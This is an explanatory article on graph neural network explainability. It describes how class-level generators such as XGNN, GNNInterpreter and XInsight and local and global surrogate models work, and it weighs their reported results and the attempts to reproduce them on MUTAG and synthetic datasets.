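# Explaining graph neural networks by generating class graphs and by fitting surrogate models

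## What a graph neural network computes and what an explanation of it can be about

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and GNNs are also used for fraud detection and product recommendation. A trained GNN outputs a prediction without a reason, and its weights do not show why it labels one molecule toxic and another harmless. Researchers have therefore built explainers, which are procedures that probe a trained network and return something a person can inspect.

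One family of explainers generates small graphs that the network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence, and presents them as representative of that class. Another fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the network's outputs around a single prediction, and uses the simple model to explain that prediction. Both usually run the network on graphs that were not in its training data, which causes many of their errors.

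### From a graph to a class score

A computer stores a graph with $n$ nodes as two matrices. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, holding $d$ numbers that describe it. For an atom, these can be a 1 in the column for its element and 0 in the others. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The restriction to 0 and 1 matters for explainers because the standard way to optimise anything in a neural network is to change numbers by small amounts, and an entry of $A$ between 0 and 1 has no meaning in a molecule.

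The network works in layers. In each layer, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, set it out, every node $v$ collects the vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and merges the result with its own vector:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

The starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's row of $X$. The usual name for this step is message passing, and GNN designs differ mainly in their choice of the two functions. A much-used version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. It updates all nodes at once:

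$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde{D}^{-\frac12}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-\frac12}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current node vectors, one per row. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ mixes the features in the same way for every node, and it is the only part that training changes. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from each node to itself, so that a node's own vector contributes to its update. $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges each node has in $\tilde{A}$, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers keeps well-connected nodes from dominating the rest. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, and might for example replace negative numbers with zero.

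In general, $k$ layers carry information $k$ steps through the graph. For example, suppose three nodes in a row each have a single feature, equal to 1 for the left node and 0 for the other two, and the weight is 1. After one layer, the left node has the value 0.5, the middle node about 0.41 and the right node still 0. After two layers, information from the left node has reached the right node, which now has a value of about 0.17.

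In node classification, the network predicts each node's label from that node's final vector. In graph classification, the label belongs to the whole graph, so the network must first pool all the node vectors into one, the graph embedding $h_G$. Summing the vectors preserves how many nodes of each kind there are, while averaging preserves only the proportions. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which trains a generator to build high-scoring graphs, explained molecule classifiers that average. Such a classifier gives two unconnected copies of a molecule the same embedding as one, and a nitro group makes up a larger share of the embedding in a small graph than in a large one.

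Xu and colleagues proved that a message-passing network cannot distinguish two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot distinguish. The test repeatedly relabels nodes according to their neighbours' labels. If all nodes have the same feature, neither the test nor the network can distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Such a network therefore cannot always correctly determine whether an unlabelled graph contains a triangle, even if triangles often appear in its explanations.

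Final layers turn the embedding into one number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(f(G)=c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling the logit from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 to the probability, so an explainer that works on logits can rank the same changes differently from one that works on probabilities. With three or more classes, logits and probabilities also differ because the probability of class $c$ rises when the other logits fall.

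### The datasets that recur

Cora is the usual example for node classification. It is a citation network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 links. Each document belongs to one of seven classes and has 1,433 features that record the words in it. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled documents per class, 140 in all, and tested on 1,000 others. Because the dataset is one graph, an instance is a node together with the neighbourhood that message passing can reach.

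MUTAG is the standard dataset for graph classification. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MUTAG* describes it as a collection of nitroaromatic compounds, with the task of predicting whether each one causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The molecules are small, averaging 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds, and the dataset has seven types of atom, according to the *XGNN* paper by Yuan and colleagues. The data come from *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, a 1991 review of the chemical literature by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, who fitted a formula to 188 compounds. They found that a compound's mutagenicity depends mainly on how strongly it repels water and on the energy of its lowest unoccupied electron orbital, and that molecules with three or more fused rings are far more potent than those with one or two.

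All 188 molecules in MUTAG are nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group (NO<sub>2</sub>) cannot by itself separate the two classes. Papers on explainers nevertheless often treat the group as a sign of the mutagenic class. For example, the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) names carbon rings and the nitro group as patterns that a good explanation of that class might recover. A network that does well on MUTAG must be using something more, perhaps the number of nitro groups or what they are attached to.

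A larger dataset, Mutagenicity, has 4,337 molecules, of which 2,401 are confirmed mutagens. Homberg, in *The Mutagenicity Dataset*, warns that some papers call it MUTAG. The same confusion appears in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023), which describes "Mutag" as 4,337 molecules but cites the 1991 paper on 188 compounds as its source. It is therefore worth checking the molecule counts before comparing two results reported on MUTAG.

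In the Mutagenicity dataset, many different structures can put a molecule in the positive class. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) refers to 39 motifs (small recurring subgraphs) that chemists have linked to mutagenic behaviour, and to other structures that may suppress it. Some earlier work treated two textbook motifs, the amino group (NH<sub>2</sub>) and the nitro group, as true causes, but *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) objects that NH<sub>2</sub> reaches full potency only after microsomal activation, and that the dataset covers only studies without this activation.

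Synthetic datasets avoid such disputes because their makers plant the motifs. In BA-Shapes, a node-classification dataset, 80 five-node "houses" are attached to a random base graph of 300 nodes, and each node is labeled by whether it belongs to a house and, if so, where in the house it sits. In BA-2Motifs, the task is to classify whole graphs, which have a house attached in one class and a five-node ring in the other. The planted rule is certain, but it describes the data, and the trained network may not have captured it perfectly, as Yuan and colleagues note in their survey. The Spurious Motifs dataset can be used to test for this gap. Each of its 18,000 graphs joins a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif. The label depends on the motif alone, but the makers also correlate the base with the label to a degree they can adjust. The stronger the correlation, the better a network can score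 by using the base and ignoring the motif.

### The two-motif classifier, off-distribution graphs and faithfulness

When an explanation of a real network looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the explainer is wrong or the network behaves strangely. It is easier to tell with an invented network whose rule is known, such as the two-motif classifier. This classifier outputs a logit of 2 for the positive class when a graph contains motif A, motif B, or both, and a logit of −2 when it contains neither.

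| Graph | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| contains A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| contains A only | 2 | 0.88 |
| contains B only | 2 | 0.88 |
| ordinary graph with neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| fragment left after cutting A and B out | $u$ | 0.12 if $u = -2$ |

The last row describes the fragment that remains, perhaps in several disconnected pieces, when both motifs are cut out of a molecule. Explainers often delete part of a graph in this way to find out whether the network depended on it. The fragment's logit is $u$. Unless stated otherwise, $u$ is −2, the value the rule gives. But training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the training graphs, so if none of those resembles the fragment, training does not determine $u$. Two networks could agree on every graph in the dataset and still give the fragment logits of −2 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.95.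 A graph unlike anything the network was trained on is called an off-distribution graph.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network does, as opposed to what is true of the data. Yuan and colleagues write in their survey that explainers should find the features that are important "for the model, not our humans". Suppose that only motif A makes a compound harmful, but B happened to occur in many of the harmful training molecules. The two-motif classifier responds to either. An explanation that points to B is then faithful, even though B does not make compounds harmful. An explanation that mentions only A would be right about the chemistry but would misreport the network. Agreement with a planted motif, or with NO<sub>2</sub>, is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless there is separate reason to think the network learned that rule.

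Off-distribution graphs complicate the definition. When $u$ is 1, the network gives the fragment a probability of 0.73, so the statement "cutting out both motifs lowers the probability only from 0.88 to 0.73" faithfully describes what it computes. But ordinary graphs without the motifs get 0.12, so concluding from the small drop that the motifs hardly matter would be badly wrong for every graph the network is likely to process. An explanation is faithful over a particular set of graphs, and explainer papers do not always state which set they mean.

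### Two problems, stated formally

A class-level explanation is meant to show what makes the network predict a given class, for no particular input. Many papers call it "model-level". Yuan and colleagues, in the *XGNN* paper, state the problem as a search for the graph that maximises the probability of class $c$:

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ P(f(G)=c)$$

This formula doesn't refer to data, so the search runs over all graphs, or over whichever graphs the researcher allows, and the winner need not look like any real molecule. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term differently. It starts from a set of graphs that the network assigns to class $c$, and defines a model-level explanation as a distinctive pattern that commonly appears in that set and that the network also assigns to $c$. A common pattern with a probability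 of 0.8 can meet this definition but lose the maximisation to a bizarre graph with a probability of 0.999, which fails the definition because it isn't common in the set. For the two-motif classifier, the maximisation has no single answer, since all graphs with A or B tie at 0.88.

An instance-level explanation gives an account of one prediction. A local surrogate does so by imitation. Start from the instance $G_0$, collect $m$ samples $G_1, \dots, G_m$ near it, run the network on each, and choose from a family $S$ of simple models the one that comes closest to the network's outputs:

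$$g^* = \underset{g \in S}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi(G_i)\,\big(f(G_i) - g(G_i)\big)^2$$

In this formula $f$ is the network's numerical output, a logit or a probability, and the weight $\pi(G_i)$ is larger for samples closer to $G_0$. If $g$ is a weighted sum of binary variables that each indicate whether some part of the graph is present, its coefficients are the explanation. The idea was already popular for images when its best-known form, LIME, was extended to node classification as GraphLIME. It relies on the assumption, stated in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, that a simple model can capture the network's behaviour close to one input, however complicated the network is overall.

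It is hard to say which graphs are close to a given graph, because, as the survey points out, there is no obvious definition of a graph's neighbourhood. For example, deleting one edge from a five-node ring is only a single edit, but the result is no longer a ring.

Instance-level explanations refer to real inputs and are easier to understand, but an expert may have to check many of them before trusting the network. Checking a few generated graphs per class takes much less time, but these graphs are less precise about any particular prediction and, according to the survey, may show patterns that do not exist in the real world.

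### What "generation-based" and "surrogate" mean in the literature

Generation-based explainers of graph neural networks are no longer all model-level. The two terms covered the same work in 2020, when the survey by Yuan and colleagues could list only one class-level method, XGNN. Of the five generation-based methods that Kakkad and colleagues list, XGNN and GNNInterpreter explain a class, while RG-Explainer, GFlowExplainer and GEM each produce a subgraph of one given input. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) counts generation-based explainers among the instance-level types and treats XGNN separately. Chen and colleagues, in *Generative Explanations*, mostly use "generative" for explainers that train on the whole dataset and then pick out a subgraph of each input graph.

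Class-level and instance-level methods can look almost the same mathematically. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) and some instance-level methods both learn a probability distribution over explanation graphs. GNNInterpreter fits its distribution to a class by gradient ascent, while the instance-level methods use a small neural network to predict a distribution for the graph at hand. A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether the explainer needs an input graph to explain. If it does, its output concerns that graph, whatever the method is called.

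"Surrogate" is used even more loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the local meaning, an interpretable model that mimics the network in the neighbourhood of the current input. But Kakkad and colleagues' table of surrogate methods includes DistilnExplain, which trains a GCN without nonlinear steps to match the original network's output probabilities across the entire dataset. DistilnExplain then uses this global surrogate to explain individual predictions, so a global fit can yield instance-level explanations. This is easy to miss when papers such as *GCFX* (2026) use "local" for instance-level explanations and "global" for model-level ones.

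A surrogate does not have to be readable either. RelEx imitates the network with another GCN, which then needs its own explainer. Many instance-level explainers use soft masks, which give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, although the network learned from unweighted graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts a surrogate to weighted graphs and explains it in place of the original network.

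The approaches also differ in where they run the network, and so in how far they depend on off-distribution outputs.

| Approach | Needs an input graph | Runs the network on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level generation | no | graphs that the generator builds | XGNN, GNNInterpreter |
| Instance-level generation | yes | parts of the input graph | RG-Explainer, GFlowExplainer |
| Local surrogate | yes | altered copies of the input, or neighbouring nodes | GraphSVX, GraphLIME |
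| Global surrogate | only to explain one prediction | the dataset itself | DistilnExplain |

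## Generating a graph that maximises a class score

The search for a graph with the highest class probability adapts a technique that researchers first used on image networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called it activation maximisation. They wanted to know what a single unit inside a trained network responds to. One way to find out is to look through the dataset for the images that activate the unit most, but then someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues treated the image itself as the unknown. Holding the network's weights $\theta$ fixed, they looked for

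$$x^* = \underset{x:\ \|x\|=\rho}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ h(\theta, x)$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the image, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making every pixel value larger. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the activation fastest), took a step in that direction, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising.

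Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum, so they ran it from nine random starting images per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. For units with several maxima, they suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to whole classes. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and they searched for the image that maximised a chosen class's logit minus a penalty on the size of the pixel values. They used the logit rather than the probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

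*Feature Visualization*, an article on the same technique, argues that optimisation separates what causes a network's response from what merely accompanies those causes in the data. Suppose every training graph with motif A also has a long chain of carbon atoms attached. The chain would then appear in every one of the two-motif classifier's highest-scoring training graphs. But a search that builds graphs from nothing gains no score by adding the chain, and can leave it out.

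### Why the image method fails on graphs

Yuan and colleagues give three reasons why this method does not work directly on graphs. The most basic is that each entry in the adjacency matrix must be 0 or 1. A gradient predicts the effect of raising an entry from 0 to 0.01, which may be quite different from the effect of adding the whole edge.

A second difficulty is that intermediate results can't be read. A blurred graph can be misleading, whereas a blurred picture of a dog still looks like a dog. Three nodes joined in a row, for example, can be written as three different adjacency matrices, depending on which node is in the middle. Each possible edge appears in two of these matrices, so their average is a triangle with every edge at 0.67, even though the graph they all represent contains no ring. Averaging several maxima, which Erhan and colleagues could consider for images, is therefore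 of little use with graphs.

The third reason is that many graphs violate the rules of their field. For example, a carbon atom can form at most four bonds. A rule like this is either satisfied or violated, so it has no gradient for a search to follow.

### How XGNN builds a graph

XGNN avoids fractional edges by adding whole edges one at a time. It trains its generator, which is itself a small GNN, with reinforcement learning. The generator tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more.

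The generator starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom, or from a small graph that the user supplies. At each step, it takes the current graph $G_t$ and a candidate set containing one node of each type. For MUTAG, the candidates are carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, iodine, chlorine and bromine atoms. The generator combines the candidates with $G_t$ without connecting them, and computes a vector for every node with three graph-convolution layers.

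The generator then chooses an edge in two stages. A first set of layers turns the node vectors into probabilities, from which the generator draws a start node. The start node has to be in the current graph, so the spare nodes get probability zero. A second set of layers also uses the start node's vector and produces probabilities for the end node, which can be any other node in the graph or any spare node. Choosing a spare node adds it to the graph, while choosing a node already in the graph means the new edge closes a ring.

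The reward for the new graph $G_{t+1}$ has three parts. Writing $p(G)$ for the probability that the network under study gives to the target class, and $\ell$ for the number of classes, it is

$$R_t = \Big(p(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p(\text{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1})) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{t,r}$$

The first part of the reward is positive if the new graph scores better than an even split between the classes. The second part accounts for later steps, because half a motif may score badly even though it is needed to build a whole one. The generator completes the graph $m$ times, scores each completed graph in the same way and averages the results. Yuan and colleagues used ten of these completions, called rollouts, at every step. The third part penalises joining two nodes twice, exceeding the maximum number of nodes or, in molecules, giving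 an atom more neighbours than its valency allows. In the MUTAG experiments, any violation set the whole reward to −1.

Training then makes the chosen start and end nodes more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, by lowering the loss

$$-R_t\,\big(\log p_{\text{start}} + \log p_{\text{end}}\big)$$

The paper prints the loss with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that sign would make rewarded choices rarer. When the reward is negative, XGNN also discards the new edge and tries again from $G_t$.

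XGNN works best on networks whose score rises gradually as a motif takes shape. Suppose motif A in the two-motif classifier is a ring of five nodes, and $\lambda_1$ is 1, as in both of the paper's experiments. The first edge gives a graph with neither motif and a probability of 0.12, so the first part of the reward is 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38. If all ten rollouts end with a complete motif, the second part is +0.38 and the total is zero. If any rollout ends without one, the total is negative and XGNN removes the edge. The generator would therefore hardly ever get past its starting node, even though some graphs score 0.88. A larger $\lambda_1$ would help with networks whose score does not rise gradually.

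*Implementing XGNN* (SimonBele, 2023), a proposed addition to the software library PyTorch Geometric, describes a rollout as trying one further action, whereas in the original XGNN a rollout continues until the graph is finished. This difference matters because looking one step ahead is of little use when a motif still lacks three edges.

### What XGNN found in two classifiers

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a dataset whose classes follow a known rule. It separates graphs with a ring, such as wheels, grids and ladders, from graphs without one, such as stars, trees and paths. The nodes have no labels, so the classifier used each node's degree (its number of neighbours) as the only feature. The classifier had two graph-convolution layers, averaged the node vectors into a graph embedding, and reached a training accuracy of 0.978.

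XGNN generated graphs for both classes under several limits on the number of nodes. Every graph for the cyclic class contained a ring, and none for the acyclic class did. The predicted probabilities were high except for the cyclic graph with a three-node limit, which scored only 0.7544. According to the paper, no three-node graph scores higher. The paper concludes that the classifier very likely separates the classes by detecting circular structures.

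The design of the classifier gives some reason to doubt this. In a plain ring of any size, every node has degree 2 and so do both its neighbours. All the nodes therefore end up with the same vector, and averaging them gives that vector again. This classifier must then give every plain ring the same probability as the triangle, the only ring three nodes can form, which is 0.7544. Cutting a very long ring open makes a path. After two layers, only the three nodes nearest each end of the path have different vectors, and in a long enough path these six hardly affect the average. The classifier must therefore give a sufficiently long path a cyclic probability close to 0.75, although a path contains no ring. How long the path has to be depends on the weights. The classifier thus detects something that correlates with rings in the training graphs and in XGNN's small examples, rather than the presence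 of a ring itself.

The second test used MUTAG and a classifier with three graph-convolution layers. The classifier again averaged the node vectors, and its training accuracy was 0.963. Starting from a carbon atom, XGNN produced mutagenic-class graphs in which carbon rings and nitro groups were common. The graphs for the non-mutagenic class often contained chlorine, and the combination of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to a non-mutagenic prediction.

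Yuan and colleagues then limited the graphs to five nodes and started from each type of atom in turn, with the mutagenic class as the target. XGNN generated high-scoring graphs from every starting atom. The classifier called some graphs mutagenic even though they contained chlorine, which contradicted the pattern the researchers had just inferred. They suggest that if all graphs with chlorine should be non-mutagenic, the result exposes a limitation of the classifier, and that more emphasis on chlorine compounds in training might correct it.

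The classifier may never have followed a chlorine rule. The authors inferred one from a handful of graphs that XGNN had built to score well as non-mutagenic. Those graphs show that a molecule containing chlorine can be classified as non-mutagenic, but not that chlorine guarantees this prediction. The second experiment is useful mainly because it tested the inference by searching for counterexamples, which takes little effort with a generator.

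The paper also warns that the generated graphs may not be real compounds. XGNN ignored bond types and checked only that no atom had more neighbours than its valency permits. The carbon rings in the five-node graphs cannot be benzene rings, which have six atoms.

### GNNInterpreter: learning edge probabilities

In *GNNInterpreter*, Xiaoqi Wang and Han-Wei Shen object that XGNN needs someone to write down the rules of the field, which takes expertise and isn't always possible. XGNN also can't generate edge features or continuous node features, and it explains one neural network by training another. Their own explainer returns to gradient ascent instead of training a generator. Since each edge must be either 0 or 1, it optimises the probability of the edge instead.

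The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$L(G) = \phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\big(\psi(G),\ \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the logit for the target class, $\psi(G)$ is the graph embedding, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This second term replaces XGNN's hand-written rules by favouring graphs whose embeddings are similar to those of real members of the class. Wang and Shen set its weight $\mu$ to 10 for MUTAG, where molecules have to obey chemical rules, and to 1 for their other datasets. The term does not guarantee a meaningful graph. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two meaningless graphs with probabilities of nearly 100% and similarities above 0.9. An average can also be a poor target. If half of the positive training graphs contain motif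 A and the other half motif B, $\bar\psi_c$ lies between the two groups and may resemble neither.

For each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$, GNNInterpreter stores a number $\omega_{ij}$. The probability of an edge between them is $\theta_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(\omega_{ij})$, where the sigmoid is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ that also turns a single logit into a probability. Drawing a 0 or a 1 with that probability would block the gradient, so the method draws from the Concrete distribution, a continuous stand-in for a coin toss:

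$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

The number $\epsilon$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so for any given $\epsilon$ the edge value $\tilde a_{ij}$ changes smoothly with $\omega_{ij}$ and has a gradient. The sample is above 0.5 with probability exactly $\theta_{ij}$. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the samples closer to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\omega_{ij}=0$ and $\epsilon=0.6$, a temperature of 1 gives 0.60, whereas 0.2, the value that Wang and Shen used, gives 0.88. A similar formula draws the type of each node from a set of probabilities.

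In each round, GNNInterpreter draws ten of these soft graphs and runs the network on them, scaling every message by the value of the edge it passes along. It then averages $L$ over the ten graphs and takes one gradient ascent step on all the parameters. Once the parameters converge, it draws ordinary graphs from the final probabilities.

During the search, the network processes graphs with fractional edges, which never occurred in its training data. At a temperature of 0.2, about 22% of the samples for an edge with a probability of one half lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Fractional edges matter less as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Wang and Shen report scores for the ordinary graphs drawn at the end, so fractional edges can distort the search but do not inflate the reported scores.

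### Penalties and the independence assumption

Without further constraints the graph could keep growing by repeating a pattern that raises the logit. A budget penalty discourages this:

$$R_b = \text{softplus}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij} - B\Big)^2$$

The sum is the expected number of edges, and $B$ is the intended maximum. The function softplus$(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is clearly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is clearly positive. If $B$ is 10, the penalty is about 0.02 for an expected 8 edges and about 16 for an expected 14.

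A connectivity penalty compares the probabilities of every two edges that share a node, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is zero for two edges with equal probabilities and 1.76 for an edge at 0.9 next to one at 0.1. Likely edges therefore tend to share nodes, which helps keep the graph connected. Two more penalties keep the numbers $\omega_{ij}$ small, because at large values the sigmoid is almost flat and the gradient nearly vanishes.

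The method needs no chemical rules, but the weights of these penalties have to be tuned. Wang and Shen chose them by trying many combinations for every class. They set the budget weight to 20 for the mutagenic class of MUTAG and to 10,000 for some classes of their synthetic datasets, and in several cases they switched off the connectivity penalty.

The method assumes that every edge and every node's type is drawn independently. In a real molecule they depend on each other. A nitro group, for example, needs a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached. Wang and Shen accept that the assumption may not hold, but argue that it applies only when they draw the final graph. While the parameters are being learned, the gradient passes back through the network's message passing, which mixes information from across the graph. The gradient for one edge therefore depends on the other edges, and the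 learned parameters come to reflect these dependencies.

The gradient can coordinate the edges of a single motif by pushing all their probabilities towards 1 together, but independent edges can't express a choice between motifs. Suppose A and B are rings of five edges each, on separate nodes, and we want graphs that contain one or the other about equally often. Setting all ten probabilities to one half produces a complete A in only one of 32 draws on average, and at least one of the two motifs in only about 6% of draws. It is much better to make one motif certain. If edges are independent and there are no penalties, no set of probabilities has a higher expected score than the best single graph. GNNInterpreter formally learns a distribution over graphs, but the search pushes that distribution towards one graph. Wang and Shen recommend running it several times from different random starts if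 a class may have several distinctive patterns.

### How the two methods compare

Wang and Shen trained their own classifiers and ran both explainers on them. They drew 1,000 explanation graphs per class and averaged the probabilities of the target class, with random graphs for comparison.

| | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
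| MUTAG, time per class | 128 s | 12 s | – |
| Is_Acyclic, cyclic | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.143 |
| Is_Acyclic, acyclic | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Is_Acyclic, time per class | 45 s | 20 s | – |

On MUTAG both methods reach almost the highest possible score, but XGNN is clearly slower because it runs the network on ten completed graphs for every edge it adds. GNNInterpreter's example graph for the mutagenic class had five nitro groups, while XGNN's had one. The GNNInterpreter paper counts this in its method's favour, and its authors later confirmed that this classifier's mutagenic probability rises with the number of nitro groups. The scores for the non-mutagenic class are weak evidence of either method's quality, since random graphs already score 0.932.

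The result on Is_Acyclic is harder to interpret. Despite what Wang and Shen describe as extensive tuning, XGNN never generated a graph with more than two nodes for either class, which is too few to form a cycle. Its graphs for the cyclic class scored lower than random ones. Wang and Shen report failing to reproduce the XGNN paper's results, but they ran XGNN on a different network. The XGNN researchers had shared the weights of their Is_Acyclic classifier without the code that defines its layers, so Wang and Shen could not load it and trained a new one.

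The new classifier had four graph-convolution layers instead of two, and it pooled the node vectors by taking the maximum in each position instead of the average. Wang and Shen chose max pooling because a small local detail can decide whether a graph has a ring. This is sensible, since the end nodes of a long path barely change an average but can still change a maximum. The new classifier was also more accurate, at 1.000, but it may have given lower scores to graphs on their way to becoming cyclic. XGNN has to build at least two edges without a ring before it can close one. If the classifier assigns those graphs a high probability of being acyclic, the reward is negative and XGNN removes the edges again, as it would with the two-motif classifier. This can't be the whole explanation, because XGNN also stopped at two nodes for the acyclic class, where its graphs scored well. The experiment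 shows that XGNN can fail badly on a network that solves the task perfectly, though not that the original results were wrong.

GNNInterpreter has proved difficult to reproduce as well. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, used the public code and, having noticed that results depended heavily on the random start, ran it from 100 different starts per class. They counted a run as good if its graphs had an average probability of at least 0.9. On MUTAG all the runs for the mutagenic class were good, as were 87% for the non-mutagenic class. The Motif dataset, in which each class contains a particular small subgraph, was much harder:

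| Class | Wang and Shen, mean probability | Vasilcoiu and colleagues, mean over 100 runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.918 | 0.787 | 41% |
| House-X | 0.999 | 0.276 | 11% |
| Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 6% |
| Complete-5 | 0.998 | 0.131 | 7% |

The original figures came from 1,000 graphs drawn after a single run, so they measured variation within that run, not between runs. The two sets of numbers are compatible if the original figures came from successful runs.

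Vasilcoiu and colleagues attribute most of the instability to small graphs. Adding or removing a single edge can take the class probability from 1 to 0, so the score behaves as if it were discrete even though the edges are continuous. Training was steadier on Reddit discussion threads, where graphs have hundreds of nodes and one edge matters little. They also found that the code does things the paper does not mention, such as raising and lowering the weight of the budget penalty during the search, which sometimes decided whether a run succeeded. With the penalty weights printed in the paper, the Motif runs produced empty graphs.

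They did confirm the difference in speed: on MUTAG, the method took 0.79 seconds and XGNN took 38.83. But the time needed to get a good explanation also includes failed runs. At a success rate of 6%, a user needs about 17 runs on average to get one good explanation for Complete-4, which takes more than five minutes at 19 seconds per run. They judged the MUTAG explanations no closer to the data than XGNN's. This comparison is not quite like for like, because they measured an accuracy of only 0.83 for the MUTAG classifier that Wang and Shen had shared, below the published 0.95.

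### Sampling many graphs with XInsight

Both methods look for a maximum, but in the two-motif classifier graphs with A and graphs with B tie for it, and a person who sees only a graph with A learns nothing about B. Running the search again may or may not turn up the other motif. Laird, Madushanka and colleagues (2023), in *XInsight*, make this criticism of XGNN and propose to sample graphs in proportion to their reward. (DGX, another response to the problem, generates a set of graphs that differ from one another, as *GCFX* describes it.)

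XInsight builds graphs much as XGNN does, by choosing a start node and an end node, with an additional option to stop. The reward comes only at the end. It is the probability of the target class, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, if the network assigns the finished graph to that class, and zero otherwise. The generator is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a kind of model trained so that the probability of producing an object is proportional to the object's reward. Its training aims to satisfy the following equation for every sequence of steps that ends in a graph $G$:

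$$Z\prod_t P_F(G_{t+1}\mid G_t) = R(G)\prod_t P_B(G_t\mid G_{t+1})$$

$P_F$ is the probability of each building step, and $P_B$ is the probability of undoing that step when taking the graph apart at random. $Z$ is a single number learned during training. The same graph can be built in many orders, and without the backward probabilities, graphs with more possible orders would be generated too often. Summing the equation over all the orders that lead to $G$ makes the backward probabilities add up to 1, which leaves $P(G) = R(G)/Z$. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the original equation.

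With the two-motif classifier, XInsight should therefore produce a given graph that contains only A as often as a given graph that contains only B. Once XGNN has learned to build the graph with A, also producing the one with B would not increase its reward.

However, sampling in proportion to this reward only weakly favours the graphs that the network is most confident about. With two classes, the network assigns a graph to the target class only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so every graph with a non-zero reward has a probability between 0.5 and 1. A graph with a probability of 0.99 is sampled less than twice as often as one with 0.51. Multiplying by $\alpha$ doesn't change this, since it scales all the rewards equally. A well-trained XInsight therefore samples almost evenly from all the graphs of permitted size that the network puts in the class, and a motif's share of the sample depends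 mostly on how many such graphs contain it. If A is a triangle and B is a complex structure of ten nodes, far more graphs contain A, and a small sample could easily miss B.

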